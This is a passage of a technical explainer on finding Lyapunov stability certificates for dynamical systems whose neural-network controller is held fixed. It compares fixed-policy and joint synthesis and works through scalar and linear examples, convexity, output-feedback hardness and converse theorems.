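# Searching for a Lyapunov certificate when the neural controller is held fixed

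## The closed loop, the Lyapunov conditions and the search for a certificate

A Lyapunov function is a scalar function of a system's state that equals zero at a target state, is positive everywhere else, and falls along every path the system can take. Finding one proves that the system settles at the target. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov published the idea in 1892, and researchers now apply it to systems in which a neural network chooses the control action. Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hyperlyve* that such systems can perform very well and still behave in unexpected, sometimes catastrophic ways. In the case treated here, the network is already trained and held fixed, so only the Lyapunov function remains to be found.

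### States, policies and stability

The state x is a list of numbers describing the system at one moment, such as the angle and angular velocity of a pendulum. A policy, also called a controller, is a function π that maps the state to a control action u = π(x), such as a motor torque. The dynamics f give the next state in discrete time, xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ), and the state's rate of change in continuous time, ẋ = f(x, u).

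Feeding the policy's action back into the dynamics produces the closed loop, which is xₖ₊₁ = F(xₖ) in discrete time and ẋ = F(x) in continuous time, where F(x) = f(x, π(x)). The starting state alone determines all later states. An equilibrium is a state at which the closed loop stays put, meaning F(x) = x in discrete time or F(x) = 0 in continuous time. By convention, the target equilibrium is at the origin.

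Asymptotic stability combines two requirements. First, a small disturbance must have only small effects, meaning that for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that ‖x₀‖ < δ implies ‖xₖ‖ < ε at every later step. Second, the state must converge, meaning that if δ is small enough, ‖x₀‖ < δ also implies that xₖ tends to 0. Convergence alone is not enough, because a system could move far from its target after an arbitrarily small disturbance and still eventually return.

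This is a local property, and δ may be tiny. A user usually wants to know how large a disturbance the system can recover from. That depends on the region of attraction, the set of all starting states from which the closed loop converges to the target.

### The Lyapunov conditions

Lyapunov's method avoids computing trajectories. Take a region D around the origin and a continuous function V. In discrete time the conditions are:

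- V(0) = 0, and V(x) > 0 for every other x in D;
- V(F(x)) − V(x) < 0 for every x in D except the origin.

Bof, Carli and Schenato (2018) prove in *Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems* that these conditions make the origin asymptotically stable. Although the second inequality involves only a state and its immediate successor, it determines the system's behavior over unlimited time.

In continuous time the decrease condition becomes ∇V(x) · F(x) < 0. The gradient ∇V points in the direction of V's fastest increase, so a negative product means that V decreases as the state moves. If V is itself a network of ReLU units, which compute max(0, z), it is piecewise affine and has no gradient at its kinks. Yarbrough and colleagues instead use a one-sided derivative along the direction of motion.

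Energy is the usual intuition for a Lyapunov function, but it does not always strictly decrease. *Underactuated Robotics*, Tedrake's MIT course notes (2024), gives the example of a damped pendulum, whose energy changes at the rate −b·θ̇², where b is the damping and θ̇ the angular velocity. The energy never rises, but its rate of change is zero whenever the pendulum pauses at the top of a swing. Because the pendulum cannot stay at such a pause, LaSalle's theorem still shows that it settles to rest. From here on, a Lyapunov function must strictly decrease at every state except the target.

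### A scalar example

Consider xₖ₊₁ = 2xₖ + uₖ, a system that Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025), in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, use as a test case. Without control, any deviation doubles at each step. Suppose the policy applies u = −1.5x, but its actuator cannot push harder than 1.5 in either direction. A network with two ReLU units computes exactly this:

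π(x) = 1.5 − 1.5·max(0, x + 1) + 1.5·max(0, x − 1).

The closed-loop map F has three pieces. Between −1 and 1 it halves the state, so F(x) = 0.5x. Above 1 the actuator is at its limit and F(x) = 2x − 1.5. Below −1, by symmetry, F(x) = 2x + 1.5.

One candidate is V(x) = x². On the middle piece V changes by 0.25x² − x² = −0.75x², which is negative except at the origin. Above 1 it changes by (2x − 1.5)² − x² = 3(x − 1.5)(x − 0.5), which is negative up to x = 1.5 and positive beyond. Starting from 1.2, the state goes to 0.9 and then 0.45, while V drops from 1.44 to 0.81 to about 0.20. Starting from 1.6, the state goes to 1.7, then 1.9, then 2.3, and never comes back. At exactly 1.5 the controller's strongest push cancels the doubling, so 1.5 is a second, repelling equilibrium.

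The decrease condition therefore holds exactly on the interval (−1.5, 1.5), and that interval is the region of attraction. Tedrake gives a continuous-time counterpart, ẋ = −x + x³ with V = x²/2. V changes at the rate −x² + x⁴, which is negative for 0 < |x| < 1, and the region of attraction is (−1, 1). V gives the exact region in these simple scalar systems, but with more state variables, a given V usually accounts for only part of it.

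### From a checked region to a region of attraction

Even when the inequalities hold throughout D, a trajectory that starts in D may leave it and enter a region where they have not been checked. For example, if V = x₁² + 4x₂² and D is the square where both coordinates lie between −1 and 1, a move from (0, 0.9) to (1.2, 0) leaves the square but still satisfies the decrease condition, because V falls from 3.24 to 1.44.

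The remedy is to claim only a sublevel set, the set S of all states with V(x) ≤ ρ, where the level ρ is chosen so that S is closed, bounded and inside D. A trajectory starting in S cannot leave, because V would have to rise above ρ. Since V keeps falling and cannot go below zero, its values approach some limit c. If c were positive, the trajectory would stay among the states with c ≤ V ≤ ρ. On that closed, bounded set the drop per step has a smallest value γ > 0, so V would eventually fall below c, a contradiction. Hence V tends to 0 and the state tends to the origin, so all of S lies inside the region of attraction. This is essentially the proof Bof and colleagues give.

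In the square example, the largest usable sublevel set is V ≤ 1, an ellipse covering about 39 percent of the square's area. It excludes the corners, even though the inequalities may hold there. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022), a widely used survey, states the theorem with the whole domain as the region of attraction. That claim is too strong unless trajectories are known to stay within a closed, bounded part of the domain.

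In discrete time, a state can jump out of D without crossing its boundary, so one more precaution is needed. *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Chen, Fazlyab and colleagues, 2020) defines V everywhere a single step from D can lead and sets ρ no higher than the lowest value V takes outside D. A jump out of D from inside the sublevel set would then violate the decrease condition. The sublevel sets of V also need not be connected. *Total stability and integral action for discrete-time nonlinear systems* (2022) constructs a discrete-time system and a Lyapunov function for it whose sublevel sets are all disconnected.

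### Why simulated trajectories are not a proof

An engineer will normally have simulated a trained policy thousands of times, but those runs cover only finitely many starting states for a finite time. In the scalar example, every run that starts between −1.4 and 1.4 converges, so runs from that range give no sign of the threshold at 1.5. A run that starts at 1.500001 will diverge, but after ten steps it has reached only about 1.501 and appears to have settled.

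More complicated systems can fail in ways that are harder to find by trial. Kuznetsov (2015), in *Hidden attractors in fundamental problems and engineering models*, surveys systems in which a stable equilibrium coexists with a sustained oscillation that no trajectory starting near an equilibrium reaches. Simulations usually start near the equilibria, so they miss the oscillation. The solver's settings can also produce misleading results. Kuznetsov's example is a phase-locked loop, a circuit that synchronizes an oscillator with a reference signal. When the circuit is simulated in the software package Simulink, it locks on with the default tolerance but not with a relative tolerance of 0.001. A stable and an unstable oscillation lie so close together that the coarser steps skip over both.

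Saturation, the actuator limit in the scalar example, is known to cause such trouble in aircraft. Andrievsky, Kudryashova and colleagues (2017), in *Hidden attractors in aircraft control systems with saturated inputs*, modeled an unstable aircraft whose control surface can turn at no more than 10 degrees per second. They used a purpose-built search to find a starting point, at an angle of attack of about 32 degrees, that leads to a sustained oscillation. They call simple computer modeling unreliable for these systems. Kuznetsov quotes a 1997 paper that drew the same lesson from the 1992 crash of a YF-22 prototype fighter: "stability in simulations does not imply stability of the physical control system".

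Testing the Lyapunov inequalities at sampled states, instead of simulating, leaves a similar gap, because a function can satisfy them at every sample and still violate them somewhere in between. Tedrake notes that dense sampling can work if one assumes something about how smoothly the functions vary between samples, but the proof then depends partly on that assumption.

### The fixed-policy search

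The problem can now be stated exactly. Given are the dynamics f, a policy π whose weights stay unchanged, a region D, and a certificate family, which is the set of functions to search. The family might be the quadratics xᵀPx, the polynomials up to some degree, or the neural networks of a certain shape. Let p stand for the numbers that single out one member, such as the entries of the matrix P. The task is to find a p such that, for every x in D other than the origin,

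V_p(x) > 0 and V_p(f(x, π(x))) − V_p(x) < 0,

with V_p(0) = 0. In continuous time the gradient condition replaces the second inequality. Until someone has proved the inequalities for every state in D, V_p is only a candidate. Afterwards it is a certificate.

The formulation requires the target to be an equilibrium. Chen and colleagues and Long and colleagues ensure this by assuming π(0) = 0, but ordinary training does not guarantee it. If the policy's output at the target is slightly off and the state drifts away, no V can work, because V is nearly zero at states very close to the origin but not at their successors. The policy must also be a deterministic function of the state. Reinforcement learning commonly trains policies that sample actions from a distribution, so Long and colleagues follow the usual practice of keeping only the most probable action after training.

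The search involves choosing p and checking the Lyapunov conditions for all x. Both tasks are easy for a linear closed loop xₖ₊₁ = Axₖ. If the system is stable, a quadratic V always exists and can be found by solving the linear matrix equation AᵀPA − P = −Q for P, with any positive definite Q (such as the identity matrix). This method does not work for a neural policy, where a quadratic V may not suffice. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) criticizes both quadratics and fixed-degree polynomials for narrowing the search. A richer family is more likely to contain a certificate, but its members are generally harder to check.

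Checking a Lyapunov function is hard even when V is given. Yarbrough and colleagues prove that checking a ReLU network as a Lyapunov function is co-NP-complete, so the worst-case running time is expected to grow exponentially with the size of the problem. General-purpose tools for proving properties of neural networks are nevertheless used for this check. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on one such tool, describes how to prove that V decreases throughout a shell c₁ ≤ V(x) ≤ c₂ when the dynamics, the controller and V are given. The inner bound excludes a small neighborhood of the target, where V and its rate of change both shrink to zero and can't be distinguished from zero using numerical bounds. Convergence inside that neighborhood needs a separate argument.

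*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a check of this kind for a two-dimensional quadrotor. The benchmark replaces the quadrotor's equations of motion with a small ReLU network, so a successful proof applies to that network rather than to the equations. Every certificate is similarly limited by how accurately the model f describes the real system.

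### Why hold the policy fixed

A designer who can change the policy can train it together with V until the conditions hold. This is called joint synthesis. It may be impossible or unattractive if the policy is already in service, or if a regulator is reviewing one particular set of weights. Aviation is moving toward fixed models. According to The Air Current, the first version of ARP6983/ED-324, a planned standard for approving aircraft systems that contain machine learning, will cover only frozen models developed through supervised learning. It would not cover a policy trained by reinforcement learning, even a frozen one.

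An owner may also keep a controller fixed to preserve its performance. Reinforcement learning can produce policies that do very well over the long run but have no stability guarantee, and an owner who has spent months tuning one may not want to change it. Retraining may also be impossible because a supplier delivered the controller without its training data or code. *The First Open-Source Framework for Learning Stability Certificates from Data* (2025) considers controllers that are black boxes to their users, who have to judge stability from the outside. Being unable to read a network is more limiting than being unable to retrain it, because most methods for checking every state need the weights. Recorded behavior alone supports weaker conclusions.

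Designers may also search for a certificate with the policy held fixed as part of ordinary design work. *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (2026) uses certification as an acceptance test after training, when an optimization looks for a certificate with the matrices held fixed. If it finds one, the guarantee holds regardless of how the training went. If it fails, the designer can return to training with a penalty for violating the conditions, which isn't possible when the policy is frozen.

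### Routes to a certificate

The main methods for a frozen network differ in how they split the work between choosing a candidate V and checking it. Training a second neural network to serve as V allows a very large family of candidates, but the result is hard to check. Counterexample-guided loops make the check part of the search. A learner proposes a candidate, and a verifier either proves it valid or returns a state where it fails, which the learner uses in choosing the next candidate.

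Other methods work on the policy's description. Sum-of-squares optimization proves a polynomial nonnegative by writing it as a sum of squared polynomials. If the dynamics are polynomial and a polynomial replaces the network, this method can, in the simplest cases, choose V and check every state in one computation. The result applies to the real policy only with a bound on the replacement's error. ReLU networks don't need to be replaced, because y = max(0, z) holds exactly when y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0, and the proof can use these polynomial relations directly.

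## What is lost and what is gained when the controller cannot change

A fixed-policy search and joint synthesis share the same inequalities, but the fixed-policy search has to find only p, the parameters of V, while joint synthesis also has to find θ, the weights of the policy. In *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models*, Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2023) write the joint problem as finding θ and p such that the certificate conditions hold for all x in the region. Replacing θ with constants gives the fixed-policy problem.

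A fixed policy and its certificate also solve the joint problem, because a designer who is free to change the weights θ can leave them as they are. A solution to the joint problem may not solve the fixed-policy problem, because a certificate for one set of weights may not hold for another. Fixing the policy can therefore only remove solutions. The remaining solutions may or may not be easier to find, depending on the certificate family and the kind of policy.

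### Two repairs for one violated inequality

Dai, Landry and colleagues (2021) point out in *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* that the decrease condition, V(f(x, π(x))) < V(x), constrains V and the policy at the same time. The policy determines the next state, and V assigns that state a value. If the inequality fails at some state, a designer who controls both can change V or change where the policy sends the state, but a designer with a fixed policy can only change V.

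A linear system with two state variables shows both repairs. At each step, x₁ becomes x₁ + 2x₂ + u and x₂ becomes 0.5x₂. In matrix form, xₖ₊₁ = Axₖ + Buₖ, where A has rows (1, 2) and (0, 0.5) and B = (1, 0). Under the policy u = −0.5x₁, the closed-loop matrix has rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5). Both eigenvalues are 0.5, so the closed loop is stable. But V = x₁² + x₂² is not a Lyapunov function for it. From (0, 1) the state moves to (2, 0.5), and V rises from 1 to 4.25 because x₁ grows temporarily before the state converges to the origin.

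One repair reshapes V to x₁² + px₂², which puts more weight on x₂. At (0, 1) the value now goes from p to 4 + 0.25p, a decrease if p is above 16/3, or about 5.33. Other states demand more. In general V changes by

−0.75x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + (4 − 0.75p)x₂²,

which is negative at every state except the origin exactly when p > 64/9, or about 7.11. The most demanding states lie along the line through (4, 3). With p = 8 the value at (0, 1) falls from 8 to 6, and the policy has not changed.

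The other repair keeps V and changes the policy to u = −0.5x₁ − 2x₂. The new term cancels the 2x₂ in the dynamics, so each step halves both coordinates. The original V = x₁² + x₂² then falls to a quarter of its value at every step.

The policy thus determines which shapes of V can work. Any positive p works under the revised policy, but the original policy requires the level sets of V to be ellipses more than 8/3 times as long in the x₁ direction as in the x₂ direction. A certificate family containing only multiples of x₁² + x₂² would have no certificate for the original policy, and the single state (0, 1) would be enough to prove that.

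The narrower ellipses can also shrink the certified region. Suppose the model is reliable only in the square where both coordinates lie between −1 and 1. With the revised policy, the original V certifies the whole unit disk, which has an area of about 3.14. With the original policy, the largest ellipse that any quadratic V can certify has an area just under 1.18, even if V includes a cross term x₁x₂. A non-quadratic V might cover more of the square, but it could not cover (0, 1), because the original policy sends that state to (2, 0.5), outside the square.

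Changing the policy also has drawbacks. At (0, 1) the original policy applies no control, while the revised one applies −2, which may exceed what the actuator can deliver. The revised policy also needs a sensor for x₂. If only x₁ is measurable, every linear policy has the form u = kx₁ and sends (0, 1) to (2, 0.5) for any k. The designer then has to reshape V even when free to choose k.

### Relaxing the condition instead

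A third option keeps both V and the policy and relaxes the requirement that V decrease at every step. Along the original closed loop from (0, 1), V = x₁² + x₂² takes the values 1, 4.25, 4.06, 2.27, 1.004 and 0.39. After five steps V is below its starting value, and in this system that holds from every starting state except the origin. Long and colleagues find step-by-step decrease hard to achieve for policies that come from reinforcement learning, so they require only that a weighted average of V over the next M steps be lower than V now, where the weights are nonnegative and average at least 1. The example satisfies this with M = 5 and all the weight on the fifth step.

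In this example, the relaxation amounts to reshaping V. Let W(x) be the sum of V over the current state and the next four. One step along the trajectory replaces the first term with the value of V five steps ahead, which is smaller, so W falls at every step and is an ordinary Lyapunov function. The designer did not have to guess the shape of W, because it follows from V and the closed-loop dynamics. However, the check is harder because the proof has to follow the policy through five consecutive steps instead of one, which for a neural network means five copies of the network.

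### How joint synthesis uses its extra freedom

Dai and colleagues represent both V and the policy as neural networks. A mixed-integer program, an optimization that combines continuous variables with yes-or-no choices, finds the states where the conditions are violated most. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights of both networks to reduce the violation. In simulations of a two-dimensional quadrotor from 10,000 starting states, the resulting policy brought 9,996 to a hover, compared with 8,078 for a linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a linear policy that minimizes a quadratic cost. Dai and colleagues attribute part of the difference to thrust limits, which their policy takes into account and the LQR does not. A fixed-policy search could not have produced that improvement because it does not change the closed loop's behavior.

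In *Joint Differential Optimization and Verification for Certified Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2022) place the fixed-policy search inside a problem that also changes the policy. The inner problem searches for a certificate for the current policy. It includes a slack variable c, the amount by which the conditions must be loosened before a solution exists. If c reaches zero, the solution is a certificate. Otherwise, the outer problem computes how c depends on the policy's parameters and adjusts them to lower c. When the policy is frozen, a positive c still measures how far the search fell short, but the only remaining options are to enlarge the certificate family or try another method.

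The extra freedom can also hurt training. In continuous time, the decrease condition depends on the product of V's gradient and the direction of motion, so a poor V early in training pushes the policy in a poor direction. Edwards and colleagues saw this in their tool Fossil 2.0, which trains a certificate and a controller together. They added a term to the training objective that rewards motion toward the origin regardless of the current V. Across 60 runs on six test problems, the success rate rose from 80 percent to 96.67 percent, and the average time of a successful run fell from 10.64 to 7.14 seconds. A fixed policy avoids this problem because the direction of motion at each state does not change during the search.

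### Convexity with a fixed policy

The main mathematical gain appears when V is linear in its coefficients. Such a V has the form

V_p(x) = p₁φ₁(x) + … + pₘφₘ(x),

where the designer chooses the functions φᵢ in advance, for example x₁², x₁x₂ and x₂². Take any state x and run the network once to get the next state F(x), which is now just a list of numbers. The decrease condition at x becomes

p₁[φ₁(F(x)) − φ₁(x)] + … + pₘ[φₘ(F(x)) − φₘ(x)] < 0.

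The brackets contain known numbers, so this inequality is linear in p, however complicated the network is. The condition V_p(x) > 0 is also linear in p. Each state therefore rules out all coefficients on one side of a flat boundary. The coefficients that remain valid at every state form a convex set, so the average of two certificates for the same policy is also a certificate.

Chen and colleagues use this for quadratics xᵀPx and ReLU policies. Their set of valid matrices P is convex, with one linear constraint per state plus the requirement that P be positive definite. Multiplying V by a positive number does not affect whether it is valid, so they also cap P at the identity matrix. Imposing the constraints at only a finite sample of states enlarges the set, so sampling never discards a valid P. In the two-variable example, the constraint at (0, 1) removes every p up to 16/3, and the one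 at (4, 3) removes the remaining invalid values. This convex structure makes cutting-plane methods possible. It is lost if V is a neural network, because the network's weights enter the inequality nonlinearly.

Convexity in p makes it easy to find a V that fits a sample of states, but proving that V works between those states is still hard because it requires reasoning about the network over the whole region.

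With the policy free as well, products of unknowns appear. Write the policy in the example as u = −0.5x₁ + kx₂ and the candidate as V = qx₁² + x₂². At (0, 1) the decrease condition is q(2 + k)² + 0.25 < 1, in which q multiplies the square of 2 + k. Averaging two solutions can now fail:

| | k | q | V one step after (0, 1), from V = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised policy | −2 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Original policy | 0 | 0.1 | 0.65 |
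| Average of the two | −1 | 1.05 | 1.30 |

The first two rows are pairs of policy and certificate that are valid at every state, but their average fails at (0, 1). The set of valid pairs is therefore not convex, and a search that improves one pair in small steps can get stuck between regions that contain solutions.

Sum-of-squares methods have the same difficulty. Dawson and colleagues note that the optimization is convex when only the certificate or only the controller is unknown. When both are unknown, it becomes nonconvex and often runs into numerical trouble. A designer can alternate between the two, but each certificate step still holds the controller fixed.

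### What linear systems show about difficulty

Products of unknowns do not by themselves make a problem hard. In the example, dividing V by q turns it into x₁² + px₂² with p = 1/q, and the exact condition for a valid pair becomes p > (16/9)(2 + k)². This change of coordinates keeps the same solutions, but the valid pairs now fill the convex region above a parabola.

This trick works for linear systems in general, provided that the policy can use the full state. Let u = Kx, where K is the gain matrix. If K is fixed, we can determine in polynomial time whether the closed loop is stable by solving the linear matrix equation (A + BK)ᵀP(A + BK) − P = −Q. A positive definite solution P exists exactly when the closed loop is stable.

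If K is unknown, the condition that (A + BK)ᵀP(A + BK) − P be negative definite contains products of K and P. Substituting R = P⁻¹ and Y = KR removes them. The condition then requires a block matrix with rows (R, (AR + BY)ᵀ) and (AR + BY, R) to be positive definite, and every entry is linear in R and Y. Finding R and Y is therefore a semidefinite program, a convex optimization over positive semidefinite matrices, and its solution gives the policy K = YR⁻¹. For linear systems with full-state feedback, joint synthesis takes more computation than checking a fixed gain but remains tractable.

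When the policy receives only some measurements y = Cx, as with the missing sensor for x₂, it becomes u = KCx and the substitution gives Y = KCR. Y must have this form, so it can no longer be chosen freely, and the product of the unknowns K and R returns. In a 1995 survey, Blondel, Gevers and Lindquist called this output-feedback question "the most often mentioned specific open problem" in control theory.

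In *Complexity of Output Feedback Stabilization*, Ahmadi, Chaudhry and colleagues (2026) settled the question by proving that deciding whether a stabilizing K exists is strongly NP-hard, in both continuous and discrete time, even with a single measured output. This means that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve the problem unless P = NP, and "strongly" means that it remains hard even if the numbers in the matrices are small. ChatGPT 5.6 produced an initial proof in August 2026, and Ahmadi and colleagues then worked with the model to simplify it.

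The proof encodes 3SAT, a logic puzzle in which true-or-false values must be chosen so that every clause in a list has at least one true literal among its three. Each logical variable becomes one entry xᵢ of the gain. Stability of the closed loop requires 3xᵢ² − 1 ≥ 0, which keeps xᵢ away from zero, so its sign can stand for true or false. For each clause, stability also requires 3 + 2(y₁ + y₂ + y₃) ≥ 0, where each y is the corresponding xᵢ, or −xᵢ if the clause negates that variable. If all three literals are false, every y is below −1/2 and the inequality fails. Any stabilizing gain therefore gives a solution to the puzzle, and the construction also ensures that any solution gives a stabilizing gain.

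Ahmadi and colleagues found a further obstacle that does not depend on whether P equals NP. For some systems that can be stabilized, every stabilizing gain has an entry so close to zero that writing it as an exact fraction takes exponentially many digits. No polynomial-time algorithm could write down such a gain in standard form. One of these systems, with 252 state variables, needs a denominator of more than a billion bits.

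Löfberg (2026) gave a separate NP-hardness proof for continuous time that holds even with a single control input, and explained why earlier results had not settled the matter. Blondel and Tsitsiklis had shown hardness when each entry of K must lie in a prescribed interval, but that restriction makes full-state design, which is otherwise solvable in polynomial time, NP-hard too. Others had shown that matrix inequalities with products of unknowns are NP-hard in general, but a particular problem of that form could still be easier to solve.

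For linear output feedback, fixing the gain turns an NP-hard design problem into a polynomial-time check. This contrast does not carry over directly to neural policies, because verifying a ReLU policy with fixed weights is still hard, and NP-hardness describes the worst case, not the typical one. Fixing the policy still makes the problem smaller and sometimes easier to search, but it leaves fewer solutions in a given certificate family, or none.

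### Direct comparisons of fixed and joint search

Experimental evidence on how this trade works out in practice is thin. The closest thing to a controlled comparison comes from Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Stabilizing Policies in Stochastic Control Systems*. They ran essentially the same learning algorithm with the policy's weights either frozen or trainable, on a system with two state variables and random disturbances. Their certificate is a ranking supermartingale, a counterpart of a Lyapunov function whose expected value must fall at every step until the state reaches a target set. They first trained the neural policy with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for a varying number of iterations, with ten random seeds each:

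| Pre-training iterations | Certified with policy frozen | Certified with policy trainable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 30 | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| 40 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 50 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Joint training succeeded in 28 of 40 runs and the frozen policy in 25, a difference small enough to be chance. The amount of pre-training mattered far more, and neither version succeeded without any. In this experiment, joint training rarely rescued a bad policy and was unnecessary for a good one. In one failed joint run, the decrease condition held everywhere except at a single state. Žikelić and colleagues explain that fixing this violation would have required both networks to change over the whole state space, which gradient descent is unlikely to achieve.

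Edwards and colleagues compared an LQR policy computed in advance with a policy that Fossil 2.0 learned together with the certificate. The two test problems were otherwise identical, with two state variables and a small neural certificate. Both versions succeeded in all ten runs, taking an average of 4.45 seconds with the fixed LQR policy and 1.23 seconds with the learned one. Learning took 0.19 and 0.28 seconds respectively, so nearly all of the difference arose in verification. Joint training may have produced closed loops that were easier to verify, but the experiment did not test this. Edwards and colleagues caution that an LQR policy with a different cost function might do better or worse. The learned policy was also linear, so neither version involved a neural controller. The certificate proves that the state reaches a target region and stays there while avoiding unsafe states, which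 is a different property from convergence to a point.

Wang and colleagues report a larger advantage for joint search. Their method found a Lyapunov function for all three test systems where the goal was stability. The baseline, which trained a policy for reward and then searched for a certificate, succeeded on one. The two methods trained their policies differently, so the result does not isolate the effect of freezing the weights. The policies were also polynomials, not networks, and the conditions required only that V never rise, which is weaker than the strict decrease needed here. In the two failures, the baseline found no polynomial certificate of degree six or less. Those policies may have been unstable, or stable with a Lyapunov function outside the family searched.

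## Whether the chosen family of functions contains a certificate

Every stable closed loop has a Lyapunov function if the map F is continuous. That function need not be a quadratic, a degree-six polynomial or a small neural network, and some stable loops have no polynomial Lyapunov function of any degree.

### Why every stable loop has a Lyapunov function

A converse theorem shows that stability implies the existence of a Lyapunov function. *Classical Converse Theorems in Lyapunov's Second Method* (Kellett, 2015) surveys these results, including one that applies directly to discrete-time closed loops. If F is continuous and the origin is globally asymptotically stable, then there is an infinitely differentiable V that is zero at the origin and positive elsewhere, tends to infinity with ‖x‖, and satisfies V(F(x)) ≤ V(x)/e for every x, where e ≈ 2.718. A ReLU policy puts kinks in F but leaves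 it continuous, so the theorem still guarantees a smooth V when the loop is stable in this sense.

The standard construction, which José Luis Massera introduced in 1949 for differential equations, adds up the whole future trajectory. In discrete time it reads

V(x) = α(‖x₀‖) + α(‖x₁‖) + α(‖x₂‖) + …, with x₀ = x.

V(x) is the sum of α(‖xₖ‖) over the states xₖ of the trajectory that starts at x. Moving one step along the trajectory removes the first term, so V falls by exactly α(‖x‖). The function α must shrink fast enough near zero to keep the sum finite. In continuous time, an integral replaces the sum. For ẋ = −x³, the state decays so slowly that the integral of x² along the trajectory is infinite, but the integral of x⁴ is x²/2, where x is the starting state, and this is a valid Lyapunov function.

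This construction proves that a Lyapunov function exists but seldom gives a formula for it. Evaluating V at one state requires computing the entire trajectory from that state, which Lyapunov's method is meant to avoid. Linear loops are an exception, because with α(s) = s² the sum equals the quadratic xᵀPx, where P solves the linear matrix equation for Q = I.

The saturated scalar example from the first section shows the difficulty. Between −1 and 1 the map halves the state, so V, the sum of squared states along the trajectory, is (4/3)x². Between 1 and 1.25 the state needs one step to return to [−1, 1], and V becomes x² + (4/3)(2x − 1.5)². Between 1.25 and 1.375 it needs two steps, and the formula changes again. V has infinitely many such pieces, which accumulate toward 1.5, although x² certifies the same interval.

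Stopping the sum after N terms gives a function that a computer can evaluate, like the five-term sum W in the two-variable example. But N must be large enough that every trajectory is closer to the target after N steps than at the start, and the converse theorem doesn't give a value for N. Other constructions that Kellett describes have similar drawbacks. Taro Yoshizawa's uses the largest value that α(‖x(t)‖)eᶜᵗ reaches, which again depends on the whole trajectory. Vladimir Zubov's requires solving a partial differential equation whose solution rises to 1 at the edge of the region of attraction.

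### Polynomial certificates on bounded regions

Polynomials are a natural family to search, and *Exponentially Stable Nonlinear Systems have Polynomial Lyapunov Functions on Bounded Regions* (Peet, 2007) gives conditions under which that family contains a certificate. The theorem applies to a system ẋ = F(x) with n state variables if F is n + 2 times continuously differentiable and the system is exponentially stable on a ball. Exponential stability here means that, for fixed positive μ and δ, ‖x(t)‖ ≤ μ‖x(0)‖e^(−δt) for every starting state in the ball. Under these conditions, some polynomial V lies between two positive multiples of ‖x‖² and decreases at a rate of at least γ‖x‖² throughout the ball, for some γ > 0.

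The proof starts from a smooth Lyapunov function V₀, which a converse theorem provides, and approximates it by a polynomial. The Weierstrass theorem of 1885 guarantees a polynomial within any fixed error ε on a closed, bounded region, but no fixed error is small enough near the origin, where V₀ shrinks like ‖x‖². Peet therefore makes the error shrink at the same rate. Let m be the second-order Taylor polynomial of V₀ at the origin. The ratio (V₀ − m)/‖x‖² tends to zero there, so it is continuous and some polynomial q approximates it to within ε. The polynomial m + q‖x‖² then differs from V₀ by at most ε‖x‖². In continuous time the gradients must also match, which is why the theorem needs so many derivatives.

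For polynomial F, *A Converse Sum of Squares Lyapunov Result with a Degree Bound* (Peet and Papachristodoulou, 2012) shows that V can also be a sum of squares, and bounds its degree. Neither theorem covers a ReLU policy, because the closed loop is not differentiable at the policy's kinks.

Korda (2022), in *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks*, proved a version that does allow kinks. It applies in discrete time to polynomial dynamics f and a Lipschitz policy, meaning one whose output changes by at most a constant times the change in its input. Every ReLU network qualifies. Korda also assumes that a twice continuously differentiable function W exists with

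W(F(x)) − W(x) ≤ −‖x‖² and W(x) ≥ ‖x‖² for every x.

On any closed, bounded region X there is then a polynomial V that satisfies the same two inequalities.

To prove this, Korda uses Peet's approximation to choose a polynomial V with |V(x) − W(x)| ≤ ε‖x‖² on X and on all the states that one step from X can reach. If L is the Lipschitz constant of F on X, then ‖F(x)‖ ≤ L‖x‖, because F(0) = 0. Replacing W by V costs at most ε‖F(x)‖² at the next state and ε‖x‖² at the current one, so

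V(F(x)) − V(x) ≤ −‖x‖² + εL²‖x‖² + ε‖x‖² = −(1 − ε(1 + L²))‖x‖².

The right-hand side is negative whenever ε < 1/(1 + L²). For example, if F can double distances (L = 2), ε must be below 1/5. V also stays above (1 − ε)‖x‖², and multiplying V by a suitable constant restores the original inequalities. The discrete-time condition contains no gradient, so only the values of V and W have to match, and the kinks in F cause no problem.

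### When a kink sits at the target

Korda could not derive the existence of W from exponential stability, and a one-dimensional example shows that it does not follow. Take the system xₖ₊₁ = 2xₖ + uₖ again, now with the policy

π(x) = −4·max(0, x) + 2.25·max(0, −x).

The closed loop maps a positive x to −2x and a negative x to −x/4. For example, a state starting at 1 goes to −2, 0.5, −1 and then 0.25. Any starting state halves every two steps in this way, so the loop is exponentially stable from every starting state.

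No polynomial is a Lyapunov function for this loop, even on a tiny interval around the origin. A polynomial that is zero at the origin and positive on both sides behaves like ax²ᵏ near the origin, with a > 0. A small positive x moves to −2x, where the polynomial is about 4ᵏ times as large. The same reasoning with k = 1 rules out W. However, the two-unit ReLU network V(x) = max(0, x) + 0.4·max(0, −x) is a Lyapunov function, and it takes the values 1, 0.8, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25 along the trajectory above. Korda's semidefinite program searches polynomials in the neurons' outputs as well as the state, a family that includes piecewise functions of this kind.

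The kink causes trouble because it is at the target. If no neuron switches exactly there, an exponentially stable loop with polynomial dynamics is smooth near the target, and so is the sum of ‖xₖ‖² along a trajectory, as a function of the starting state. The sum then needs smoothing only farther out, where its decrease is large enough to absorb a small error. Korda's argument then gives a polynomial certificate on any closed, bounded subset of the region of attraction that trajectories do not leave.

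### Smooth systems without a polynomial Lyapunov function

Kinks are not the only obstacle. In 2011 Ahmadi, Krstic and Parrilo published a system with two state variables and no network,

ẋ = −x + xy, ẏ = −y,

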